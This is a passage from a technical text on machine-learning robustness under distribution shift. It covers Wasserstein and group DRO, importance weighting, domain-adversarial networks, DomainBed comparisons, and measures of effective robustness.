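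A Wasserstein ball lets the adversary create new inputs. Let c(z, z₀) be the cost of turning the example z₀ = (x₀, y₀) into z. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the average cost of the cheapest plan for turning one into the other:

W_c(P, P₀) = inf_M E_M[c(Z, Z₀)]

where M ranges over all such plans, that is, all ways of pairing examples from P with examples from P₀. The ball contains every P with W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ. Setting the cost of changing a label to infinity restricts the adversary to changing inputs.

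The third construction requires someone to divide the data into groups beforehand. If P_g is the distribution within group g, then Q contains every mixture Σ_g q_g P_g. The expected loss is linear in the proportions q_g, so the worst mixture puts everything on a single group, and the objective becomes

min_θ max_g E_{(x,y)∼P_g} [ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

This set can include distributions very far from the training data, such as one made up entirely of a group that makes up only 1% of that data. But the adversary has very few choices, because the distribution within each group is fixed.

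| Uncertainty set | What the adversary changes | Usual limit | A change it cannot make |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-divergence ball | Weight of each training example | Divergence of at most δ | An image unlike any in the training data |
| Wasserstein ball | The inputs themselves | Average cost of at most ρ | A large alteration to most images |
| Mixtures of groups | Proportion of each known group | None | A different mix of cases inside one group |

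### A price on moving examples

Searching over every distribution in a Wasserstein ball looks hopeless, since there are infinitely many and most have no convenient description. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoid the search with a duality result:

sup_{P: W_c(P,P₀) ≤ ρ} E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] = inf_{γ ≥ 0} {γρ + E_{P₀}[φ_γ(θ; Z)]}

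where φ_γ(θ; z₀) = sup_z {ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, z₀)}

Here ℓ(θ; z) is the model's loss on example z, and "sup" is a maximum that the adversary may only be able to approach. The adversary may move an example as far as it likes, but a penalty of γ times the cost of the move is subtracted from the loss. The surrogate loss φ_γ is the largest value of this difference that the adversary can reach or approach on one example.

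One direction of the result follows from the definition of φ_γ, which implies that ℓ(θ; z) ≤ φ_γ(θ; z₀) + γc(z, z₀) when z₀ is moved to z. Averaging over the optimal transport plan bounds the expected loss by E[φ_γ] + γρ for any distribution in the ball and any γ ≥ 0. The harder direction is to show that the best γ makes this bound an equality. We can check this directly in one dimension for the loss ℓ = az, with a > 0, and c(z, z₀) = ½(z − z₀)². For a given γ, the adversary does best by shifting each point by a/γ, which gains a²/(2γ) after subtracting the penalty γc. The sum γρ + a²/(2γ) is smallest at γ = a/√(2ρ), so the bound allows the expected loss to rise by at most a√(2ρ). Shifting every point by √(2ρ) achieves this increase, with an average transport cost of exactly ρ.

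Sinha and colleagues then stop trying to achieve a prescribed ρ. They fix γ and minimise the average surrogate loss, with a higher price meaning less robustness. The training loop is short:

1. Draw a training example z₀.
2. Starting from z₀, take gradient steps in z that increase ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, z₀). Call the result ẑ.
3. Update θ by a gradient step that lowers ℓ(θ; ẑ), treating ẑ as fixed.
4. Repeat with a new example.

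This is almost the same loop as adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD), but with a penalty for distance instead of a hard boundary at ε. Training this way took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, which is similar to other kinds of adversarial training.

The penalty can make step 2 easy to solve. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most L for each unit that the input moves. The loss then curves upwards at a rate of at most L, while the term −γ · ½‖z − z₀‖² curves downwards at a rate of γ. If γ exceeds L, the adversary's objective curves downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak, which gradient ascent reaches quickly. For example, if the loss is sin(z), then L = 1, and setting γ = 2 leaves one peak. If γ is only 0.05, the objective can have several peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at a low one.

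A single peak also justifies step 3, because the search can then find the worst point, as Danskin's theorem requires. Sinha and colleagues prove that, with a smooth loss and a large enough γ, their algorithm approaches a stationary point (where the gradient of the surrogate objective is zero) at the usual rate for training without an adversary. The proof doesn't cover networks built from ReLUs, the common units that output zero for negative inputs, because their gradients jump at zero and no finite L exists. Finding the worst perturbation for such networks is NP-hard. Sinha and colleagues therefore used a smoother unit, the ELU.

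They also prove an upper bound, or certificate, on the worst expected loss over the ball around the true distribution. With high probability, this loss is at most γρ plus the average surrogate loss on the training data, plus an error term that shrinks like 1/√n for n examples. They acknowledge that the error term can be too large to be useful for a deep network, and they leave it out of their plots of the certificate.

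### Adversarial training as a special case

If an adversary moves every example at a cost of at most ρ, the average cost is also at most ρ, so the resulting distribution lies inside the Wasserstein ball. It follows that

(1/n) Σᵢ sup_{c(z,zᵢ) ≤ ρ} ℓ(θ; z) ≤ sup_{W_c(P,P̂) ≤ ρ} E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] ≤ γρ + (1/n) Σᵢ φ_γ(θ; zᵢ)

where P̂ is the distribution that puts equal weight on each of the n examples. On the left is the adversarial training loss, with its limit on each example written as a cost. Whatever bounds the worst case over the ball therefore bounds the adversarial loss too. We can even turn the left-hand inequality into an equality by changing the distance. The infinite-order Wasserstein distance, which Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, use for a different purpose, limits the largest movement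 instead of the average. Adversarial training with budget ε is DRO over a ball of radius ε in that distance.

An adversary limited only in its average change per image is stronger than one limited on every image, because it can leave most images alone and change a few a lot. In the example of the X-ray classifier with 1,000 features, suppose we measure change by squared Euclidean distance. Moving every feature by 0.02 gives a squared distance of 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.4 per image. Removing the hospital marker moves 20 features by 1 each, which gives 20. An average limit of 0.4 therefore lets the adversary remove the marker from one image in 50, which adversarial training with ε = 0.02 never allows.

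At a new hospital, though, the marker is missing from every image, and covering that case takes a budget of 20. The same budget lets the adversary shift all 1,000 features of every image by 0.14 in the most damaging direction, which lowers the score by 14, whereas removing the marker lowers it by 2. A classifier trained on this set would have to handle changes far worse than any hospital is likely to produce, because a ball that includes the marker's absence also includes every other change at the same distance.

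Large budgets also undermine the guarantee, because a larger ρ corresponds to a lower penalty γ, and the adversary's problem no longer has a single peak when γ is too low. Sinha and colleagues saw this on handwritten digits. At their main setting, the problem was strongly concave, and so had a single peak, for 98% of training examples. The network kept at least 99% accuracy on clean digits and resisted small PGD attacks better than networks trained with FGSM or PGD. When they halved γ, the problem was no longer strongly concave for more than 10% of the examples. Under large attacks, especially in the ℓ∞ norm, the method did worse than standard adversarial training aimed at that norm. They describe the method as just another heuristic against such attacks. They also tried it on a reinforcement learning task.

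### When reweighting does not change the choice of model

An f-divergence ball contains only reweighted versions of real data, but using one to avoid the unwanted distributions in a Wasserstein ball has a difficulty, which a two-group example shows. Suppose 90% of the data come from a majority group. Model A errs on 10% of the majority and 80% of the minority, while model B errs on 20% and 40%. If the minority's share is m, A's overall error is 0.10 + 0.70m and B's is 0.20 + 0.20m. ERM picks A, which has an error of 17% against B's 22%, but B becomes the better model once m exceeds 20%.

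One would expect an adversary that can reweight the data to put more weight on the minority, where A does so badly, and thereby favour B. Hu and colleagues proved that it does not, if we count errors with the 0-1 loss (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one). Let R be a model's ordinary error and R_adv its worst-case error over an f-divergence ball. Their theorem has two cases:

- If R_adv(θ₁) < 1, then R_adv(θ₁) < R_adv(θ₂) exactly when R(θ₁) < R(θ₂).
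- If R_adv(θ₁) = 1, then every model whose ordinary error is at least as high as that of θ₁ also has a worst-case error of 1.

The reason is that all errors cost the same. An adversary free to choose any weights gains no more from a minority error than from a majority error, so it can do its worst by giving one high weight to all of A's errors and one low weight to all its correct answers. The result depends only on how many errors there are. For the Pearson divergence, shifting a probability d from correct answers to errors uses up d²/(R(1 − R)) of the budget, which gives

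R_adv = R + √(δR(1 − R))

as long as this is below 1. Raising δ doesn't help B. Its worst-case error reaches 100% at δ ≈ 3.5, and A's does so only at δ ≈ 4.9. From there on the two models tie.

If the adversary must give every example in a group the same weight, then with δ = 0.5 it can raise the minority share from 10% to 31%, and B does better.

| Adversary | Error of A | Error of B | Preferred model |
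|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 17.0% | 22.0% | A |
| Reweights any example, δ = 0.5 | 43.6% | 51.3% | A |
| Reweights whole groups, δ = 0.5 | 31.8% | 26.2% | B |
| Chooses any mixture of groups | 80.0% | 40.0% | B |

Even against the group adversary, B has the lower worst-case error only when δ exceeds 1/9, the point at which the adversary can push the minority share past 20%. The group adversary is the weaker of the two, and both models have lower worst-case errors against it. It changes which model is chosen because it cannot concentrate weight on errors wherever they occur.

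The theorem does not determine the result of training, because nobody trains a network on the 0-1 loss, which has no useful gradient. Ordinary training losses are larger for a confident error than for a narrow one, so an adversary can raise the loss by giving some errors more weight than others. Hu and colleagues show that, for models with a single real-valued output, the result is still a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss. Training with the steeper loss still optimises for the training distribution and is more sensitive to outliers. In experiments with linear models, they treated the two classes of "adult", a standard benchmark, as groups. The worst-case error over class proportions was 30.4% with either ERM or reweighting of individual examples, and 19.1% with reweighting of groups. Reweighting groups raised ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%.

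So someone has to specify the groups, which means providing information about what will change. The theorem shows why that information is useful.

### Group DRO and the Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) applied the group objective to large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Their best-known test is Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds. They made its images by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so the background is a spurious feature. Each combination of bird type and background forms a group. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.

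Their algorithm, group DRO, keeps a weight q_g for each group and alternates between the adversary and the learner:

1. Pick a group g at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(ηℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that example and η is a step size, then rescale the weights to sum to 1.
3. Update θ by a gradient step on the same example, scaled by q_g.

Groups with high losses gain weight, and the network then learns more from them. This adds less than 5% to the running time.

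At first group DRO achieved little. The networks were large enough to classify every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so the loss was close to zero in every group. A model with zero loss everywhere is optimal for both the average and the worst group, and the adversary has no group with a higher loss to put weight on. The failures appeared only on test images. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair and the rare group is blond men. ERM and group DRO both scored 41.1% on its worst group. On Waterbirds, group DRO did better than ERM under the same standard settings, but its worst-group accuracy was 20 points below its average accuracy.

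Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented the networks from fitting the training set perfectly. They either raised the penalty on large weights (the ℓ₂ penalty) to 10,000 times its usual value or stopped training after a single pass through the data. A network that cannot fit every example will make errors on some of them, and the objective determines which. With the strong penalty, accuracy on the worst group, even on the training images, was 35.7% under ERM and 97.5% under group DRO.

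| Training on Waterbirds | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong ℓ₂ penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Best settings found for each method | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |

The averages weight the four groups by their shares of the training set. The last row includes a further correction for small groups, which networks memorise more easily. It adds C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g examples, so that the adversary gives small groups more weight than it would based on their training loss alone. With the strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%.

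On Waterbirds, little of group DRO's gain over ERM comes from having an adversary. Sampling the four groups equally often gave 88.0% accuracy on the worst group, against 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for group DRO, and its average accuracy was higher than group DRO's. The adversary helped more on MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. Equal sampling overemphasised the rarest group and scored 64.8% on the worst group, below ERM's 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. *Contextures* (2025) describes group DRO as reweighting whose weights change during training. Equal sampling uses fixed weights, which were poorly chosen for MultiNLI. For convex losses, some fixed weights would give the same model as group DRO, but finding them means solving the DRO problem. For neural networks, suitable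 fixed weights may not exist.

Reweighting single examples helps somewhat on Waterbirds, despite the theorem. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy of 73.1% for CVaR DRO, compared with 64.9% for ERM. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss on the hardest fraction of the data and needs no group labels. When CVaR is computed on errors instead of losses, it ranks models by their ordinary error rate, so the gain must come from the training loss or from how training proceeds. The gain is far smaller than the gain from using known groups, and it varied by about 7 points between runs.

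In the original experiments, training against the worst group still helped when the groups were only approximately right. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced sex with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones such as smiling. Worst-group accuracy on the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the true attribute and 37.8% with ERM under the same strong penalty. Their Waterbirds results may be harder to match in practice, because they tuned the models on validation images in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and water. Someone with only the skewed training data would have very few images of waterbirds on land to set aside for tuning.

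### Changes inside a group

Group DRO is still a standard baseline. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists its accuracy on Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, as 90.6% on the worst group and 92.7% on average. On CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of identity groups can act as spurious features, it has 69.0% on the worst group and 89.9% on average. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is about 2 points on Waterbirds and 21 on CivilComments, so the method has nearly solved the problem on the synthetic images but not on real text.

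The adversary's step size is still hard to set. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which develops a variant of the method, found that large steps concentrate the weight on a few groups, while small or late steps leave the weights nearly equal, so that training behaves like ERM. It proposes using such weights when training language models on human preferences and reasoning tasks. Theoretical guarantees cover much simpler models. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) proves one for a single neuron when labels may be arbitrarily wrong, and leaves the reweighting of text sources in language-model training to future work.

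A network with high accuracy on the worst group may still use the image background. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares heat maps of the image regions that influence each network. In these maps, the ERM network relied heavily on the background, and the group DRO network used only part of the bird. The paper shows only a few selected images and proposes a competing method, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

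Accuracy also does not guarantee reliable estimates of uncertainty. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, had classifiers return a set of possible labels, with a threshold chosen so that the set should contain the right one 90% of the time. In one case, an ordinary model's sets contained the right label for 89% of all Waterbirds images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Robust training could narrow this gap, but so could choosing a separate threshold for each group, without retraining. With separate thresholds, the training method changed how often the worst group's sets contained the right label by at most 2.4 percentage points. Most of these experiments retrained only a network's last layer, though fine-tuning a whole network led to the same conclusion. Choosing separate thresholds again requires knowing the groups.

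The most direct evidence on unforeseen change comes from Jo and colleagues, who kept the same groups but changed the examples within them. In their CelebA experiment, the blond men in the training set wore no glasses and those in the test set did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original data to 59.8%, while average accuracy barely changed (92.6% to 92.4%). Group DRO's uncertainty set includes any proportion of blond men, but only blond men who look like those in the training set, and there are few of those to learn from.

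A similar change to Waterbirds lowered group DRO's score much less. Jo and colleagues restricted the waterbirds on land to waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing, and group DRO scored 91.7%, slightly above its 90.6% on the original dataset. The score rose because three species labelled as waterbirds in the original are really landbirds. With those labels corrected but no change of species, group DRO scored 94.1%, so the change of species lowered its score by about 2 points. The labelling errors also make small differences between methods on the original Waterbirds hard to interpret.

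Their remedy combines two of the uncertainty sets. The adversary chooses the proportions of the groups and can also move each example a short distance in the network's last hidden layer, where distance should reflect content better than pixel distance does. The maximum distance is proportional to 1/√n_g, so it is larger for smaller groups. On the CelebA test with glasses, this raised worst-group accuracy from 59.8% to 72.1%. The method used no information about glasses, so this is some evidence that training against a generic perturbation can help with a change that the designer did not specify. But the same method scored 90.4% when the blond men had not changed, so most of the drop in accuracy remained.

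## Domain adaptation and domain generalisation

A hospital that is about to adopt a pneumonia classifier usually has plenty of X-rays of its own, although nobody has labelled them for the purpose. Those images already show much of the coming distribution shift, so the designer can train for that one hospital instead of for the worst member of an uncertainty set. This is domain adaptation. A domain is a distribution of inputs together with a rule for labelling them. The learner has labelled examples from a source domain, with distribution p, and unlabelled inputs from a target domain, with distribution q. Its objective has no adversary:

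min_θ E_{(x,y)∼q} [ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

This loss depends on target labels, which the learner doesn't have, so every method needs some assumption about how source labels relate to target labels.

### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the assumption is that q(y|x) = p(y|x). Weighting each source example by a ratio of densities then turns an average over the source into an average over the target:

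w(x) = q(x)/p(x), so that E_p[w(x) ℓ(f_θ(x), y)] = E_q[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

If portable machines take 20% of the source images and 60% of the target images, and the two hospitals are otherwise alike, portable images get a weight of 3 (60/20) and the rest a weight of 0.5 (40/80). The unlabelled target data determine these ratios, whereas the adversary in an f-divergence ball chooses such ratios to maximise the expected loss.

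In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) showed that when the model is too simple to express the true relation between inputs and outputs, the best weight for each training example, given enough data, is the ratio of its input's test density to its training density. If the model can express that relation, equal weights are best, since examples from any region of the input space support the same fit and uneven weights only add noise. Large neural networks can probably come close to expressing the true relation, so weighting may do little for them.

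Weighting also fails when the source barely covers the target. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri show in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* that this happens even when the weights are known exactly. In one of their examples, both distributions are Gaussian with the same centre, and the target is ten times as wide as the source. A source example at the centre has a weight of 0.1. An example four source standard deviations away has a weight of about 275, but only about one source example in 16,000 lies that far out. A few extreme examples therefore determine which classifier is chosen. In a two-dimensional experiment where the source had 0.3 times the spread of the target, the test error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training examples. With 0.75 times the spread, learning succeeded fairly quickly.

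Some domains, such as greyscale and colour photographs, do not overlap at all. In *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019) point out that importance weighting is useless in such cases because there are no source examples resembling the target to weight more heavily.

### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, did not assume that the labelling rule stays the same. For any binary classifier f in a class F, they proved that

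err_T(f) ≤ err_S(f) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here err_S and err_T are the error rates on the source and the target. (With finite samples there is a further term, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows.)

Ordinary training reduces the source error. The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in F, between how often the two disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. It ignores differences between the domains that no classifier in F could respond to. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in F can reach. It is small if, for example, the old and new users of a spam filter largely agree on what counts as spam.

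The proof is short. Let f* be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. On the target, f can err only where f* errs or where the two disagree. So err_T(f) is at most err_T(f*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of d, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most ½ d(S, T).
3. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them errs, so that rate is at most err_S(f) + err_S(f*).

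Adding these up gives the bound, since err_S(f*) + err_T(f*) = λ.

Unlabelled data are enough to estimate the divergence. Researchers train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and convert its error rate e into an approximate distance, 2(1 − 2e). Random guessing gives 0 and perfect separation gives 2. The network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise hospitals was more than 99.9% accurate, so for networks of that kind half the divergence is close to 1, and the bound allows a target error rate of nearly 100%. Estimating λ requires target labels.

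### Domain-adversarial networks

Since the divergence depends on what the classifier receives as input, one way to shrink it is to learn features that look the same in both domains. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, built a network for this purpose, usually abbreviated to DANN. It has three parts. A feature extractor turns the input into a list of numbers, a label predictor maps these features to a class, and a domain classifier guesses from the same features whether the input came from the source or the target. Training proceeds as follows:

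1. Draw a batch that is half labelled source images and half unlabelled target images, and compute the features of each.
2. Compute the label loss on the source images and the domain loss on all of them.
3. Update the label predictor to lower the label loss, and the domain classifier to lower the domain loss.
4. Update the feature extractor to lower the label loss and *raise* the domain loss.
5. Repeat with a new batch. After training, discard the domain classifier.

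With parameters θ_f, θ_y and θ_d for the three parts, the objective is

min_{θ_f, θ_y} max_{θ_d} [L_label(θ_f, θ_y) − κ L_domain(θ_f, θ_d)]

where κ sets how much matching the domains counts. Ganin and colleagues raised it gradually from 0 to 1, because an untrained domain classifier gives the extractor little but noise.

Steps 3 and 4 change the domain loss in opposite directions, which standard training software doesn't allow for. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier. The layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −κ on the backward pass, so the extractor's update raises the domain loss instead of lowering it. Without the reversal, the extractor would learn features that make the domains easier to tell apart. With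 it, ordinary gradient descent can train all three parts together.

In one test, the source was about 500,000 computer-generated images of numbers and the target was photographs of house numbers. DANN closed almost 80% of the gap between a network trained only on the source and one trained on labelled target images. But it failed to adapt from handwritten digits to the same photographs, a failure that Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) mention in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. DANN was also tested on twelve tasks of judging Amazon reviews of one kind of product after training on another. It beat an ordinary network on nine of them, but its average advantage over all twelve was only 0.2 percentage points. Ganin and colleagues also discuss an earlier method, based on reconstructing reviews from corrupted copies, that helped with these tasks while making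 the domains easier to separate, which shows that features can transfer well without matching across domains.

The word "adversarial" invites confusion with the attacks of adversarial training. Unlike an attacker, the domain classifier changes no inputs, has no budget and never uses the class labels. It only learns to tell two sets of features apart, and it influences the model through the gradient that the extractor receives. DANN therefore comes with no guarantee against perturbed images, nor does it prepare a model for a third hospital. (Domain classifiers have a further use in reinforcement learning, where they help to correct simulators.)

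### When matched features force errors

Suppose that 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive, and that domain-adversarial training has succeeded completely. The features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, and the classifier makes no errors on the source. It must then do badly on the target:

1. Being always right on the source, it answers "positive" for 50% of source examples.
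2. It sees only the features, which have the same distribution in the target, so it answers "positive" for 50% of target examples too.
3. But 90% of target examples are positive. At least 40% of all target examples are therefore positives that it labels negative.

Wu and colleagues prove the general result that the target error is at least the difference between the two proportions of positives. Even if errors on the source are allowed, the source and target error rates still add up to at least 40%. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of images at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana, so perfect matching and a perfect source classifier would force a target error of at least 33.2%. Always answering "no pneumonia" in Indiana would be wrong for 1.0% of images.

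The theorem of Ben-David and colleagues still holds here, so with no source error and no divergence, λ must be at least 40%. λ may have been zero on the original images, but to equalise the distributions the extractor had to give some target positives the same features as source negatives, and no classifier can label both correctly from those features. DANN lowers the source error and the divergence but does not prevent λ from rising. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, describe the added error as unobservable, and a designer without target labels would not detect it.

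Matching the feature distributions can fail even when both domains have the same proportion of positives. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, source inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 0 and are positive above −½, while target inputs are uniformly distributed between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1½. A classifier that labels inputs between −½ and 1½ as positive is always correct in both domains. If the extractor adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs, both sets become uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so their distributions match. But the source positives are now in the upper half of the interval and the target positives are in the lower half, so a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong about every target example.

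Nothing in the objective forbids such a perverse mapping, though a trained network may never learn it. Experiments provide some evidence of milder harm. When Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four pairs of digit datasets with differing label proportions, target accuracy rose quickly in the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. They also proved a lower bound on the combined error that applies even when the features are only partly matched. The bound is loose (about 7% in the example with 50% and 90%), but *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from a bound of this kind that such methods are "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ.

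Wu and colleagues relax the matching requirement, so that no feature may be more than 1 + β times as common in the target as in the source. In the example, positives rise from 50% of the source to 90% of the target, so a ratio of 1.8 is enough to allow a perfect classifier for both domains. The method improved target accuracy when label proportions differed and did about as well as standard matching otherwise. A designer still has to choose β without seeing target labels. The objective alone also cannot rule out a mapping that pairs the wrong classes, so Wu and colleagues needed further assumptions about the data.

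### Domain generalisation and DomainBed

Domain generalisation covers the common case where there are no target data because nobody knows where the model will be used. The learner has labelled data from several domains and must do well on one it has never seen, in the hope that what the training domains have in common also holds there. This setting is much closer to unforeseen change than domain adaptation is. Group DRO can be applied by treating each training domain as a group, and DANN by training its domain classifier to distinguish the training domains from each other.

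By 2020, researchers had published dozens of algorithms for domain generalisation, tested on different datasets with different networks and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ERM and eight of these algorithms under equal conditions in DomainBed, a test suite of seven image datasets. One of them, PACS, consists of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. In each experiment, they held out one domain for testing and trained on the others. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for every algorithm and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

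Researchers also have to choose the best of the 20 settings, and in much earlier work they had not explained how. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three criteria, which were accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, average accuracy on training domains left out one at a time, and accuracy on labelled images from the test domain. They regard the last as invalid for a benchmark because it uses data that are supposed to be unavailable. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets.

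| Algorithm | Settings chosen on training domains | Chosen by leaving out a training domain | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL (matches means and covariances of features) | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Mixup (blends examples from different domains) | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MMD (matches feature distributions) | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
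| IRM (seeks features with one best classifier for all domains) | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no algorithm beat empirical risk minimisation (ERM) by more than one percentage point under any of the three model-selection methods. ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where they made that comparison, with 85.7% accuracy against 84.5% on PACS. They credit a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and say that rival methods might also improve with these changes.

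How the settings are chosen can matter more than the algorithm. On Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a spurious feature, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% when settings were chosen on the training domains. When settings were chosen on the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. IRM could evidently learn to rely less on colour, but performance on the training domains did not show which settings achieved this.

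Most of group DRO's deficit relative to ERM comes from DomainNet, a large dataset that ranges from photographs to quick doodles, where group DRO scored 33.7% and ERM 41.2%. This is probably because the doodles are hard to classify and receive most of the weight. Group DRO also considers only mixtures of its training domains, so if it trains on photographs, paintings and cartoons, its worst case does not include sketches.

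*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reported accuracy on the worst unseen domain, which might reveal an advantage that averages hide, as they did in the example of the two hospital departments. Group DRO scored 70.0% on this measure, below ERM's 71.1%. Mixup did best, with 73.1%, and its average accuracy was also 1.6 points higher than ERM's, slightly more than any margin in DomainBed.

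### The standing of the result in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still treat ERM as the baseline to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls its strength a "persistent puzzle" and cites ERM++, a more heavily tuned version that outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) starts from the DomainBed finding and examines whether it also holds for models that combine several kinds of input. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) compares methods on DomainNet and reports scores of 44.0% for ERM, 41.5% for CORAL, 38.3% for DANN and 33.3% for group DRO.

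Some newer methods report gains over ERM. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) presents one that beats ERM on all of DomainBed's real datasets, but with settings chosen on the test domain. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 86.4% for a method called SAGM and 83.8% for ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already got 85.7% from ERM in 2020, so much of that 2.6-point lead may reflect a weaker baseline. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* provides a theoretical exception by describing conditions in which pooling all the source data is provably suboptimal and a learner that uses information about the domain does better.

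DomainBed also has limits. Its designers doubt that a network should be expected to recognise cartoons after seeing only photographs, when collecting a few labelled cartoons would be easier, and they suggest hospitals and cities as more realistic domains. Each of its test domains also represents only one degree of shift. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, trained models with ERM and more than 20 other algorithms on clean and very slightly noisy digits, then tested them at ten levels of noise. They selected each algorithm's best models at the fourth level. With a small network, accuracy fell between the fourth and fifth levels from 77.8% to 47.7% for ERM and from 93.2% to 84.1% for Mixup. With a much larger network, ERM did better, falling from 97.4% to 84.0%, while Mixup fell from 85.4% to 49.2%.

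## Whether adversarial training helps with natural distribution shift

Most methods for domain generalisation need labelled data from several domains. Adversarial training needs only one dataset and a budget ε, so it would be a convenient protection against unforeseen change if it worked. The second premise in the case for worst-case training is that a model trained to withstand a bounded adversary also does better under natural shifts, which arise from how people collect data or how the world changes. Researchers have tested this on hundreds of image classifiers and a few audio models. The results depend heavily on the kind of shift, and also on how one measures improvement.

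### Effective and relative robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, argue that accuracy on shifted data alone can't show whether a new method makes a model less sensitive to the shift or just better at classifying images of every kind. In their example, one model scores 80% on an ordinary test set and 75% on shifted data, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

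To separate these, they estimate β(x), the shifted accuracy that a model without any special robustness training typically reaches when its standard accuracy is x. They fit β to 78 ordinary ImageNet models on a logit scale, log(a/(1 − a)) for an accuracy a, where the points lie close to a straight line. On ImageNetV2, a test set made by repeating the procedure behind the original one, the fit is almost perfect (r² = 1.00). The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above this trend:

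ρ(f) = shifted accuracy(f) − β(standard accuracy(f))

Relative robustness compares a model f′ with the same model f before the intervention:

τ(f′) = shifted accuracy(f′) − shifted accuracy(f)

A useful intervention needs both to be positive. Take an invented model that scores 76% on ordinary images and 60% on shifted ones, exactly on the trend. Adversarial training lowers its standard accuracy to 62%, where the trend predicts a shifted accuracy of 44%, but the new model scores 50%. Its effective robustness is +6 points and its relative robustness is −10. It holds up better than an ordinary model of the same standard accuracy, and anyone who had to classify the shifted images would still prefer the original. For a model that starts on the trend, the two measures are linked:

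τ = ρ − [β(standard accuracy before) − β(standard accuracy after)]

The term in brackets is the price, on the shifted data, of the clean accuracy that adversarial training usually gives up.

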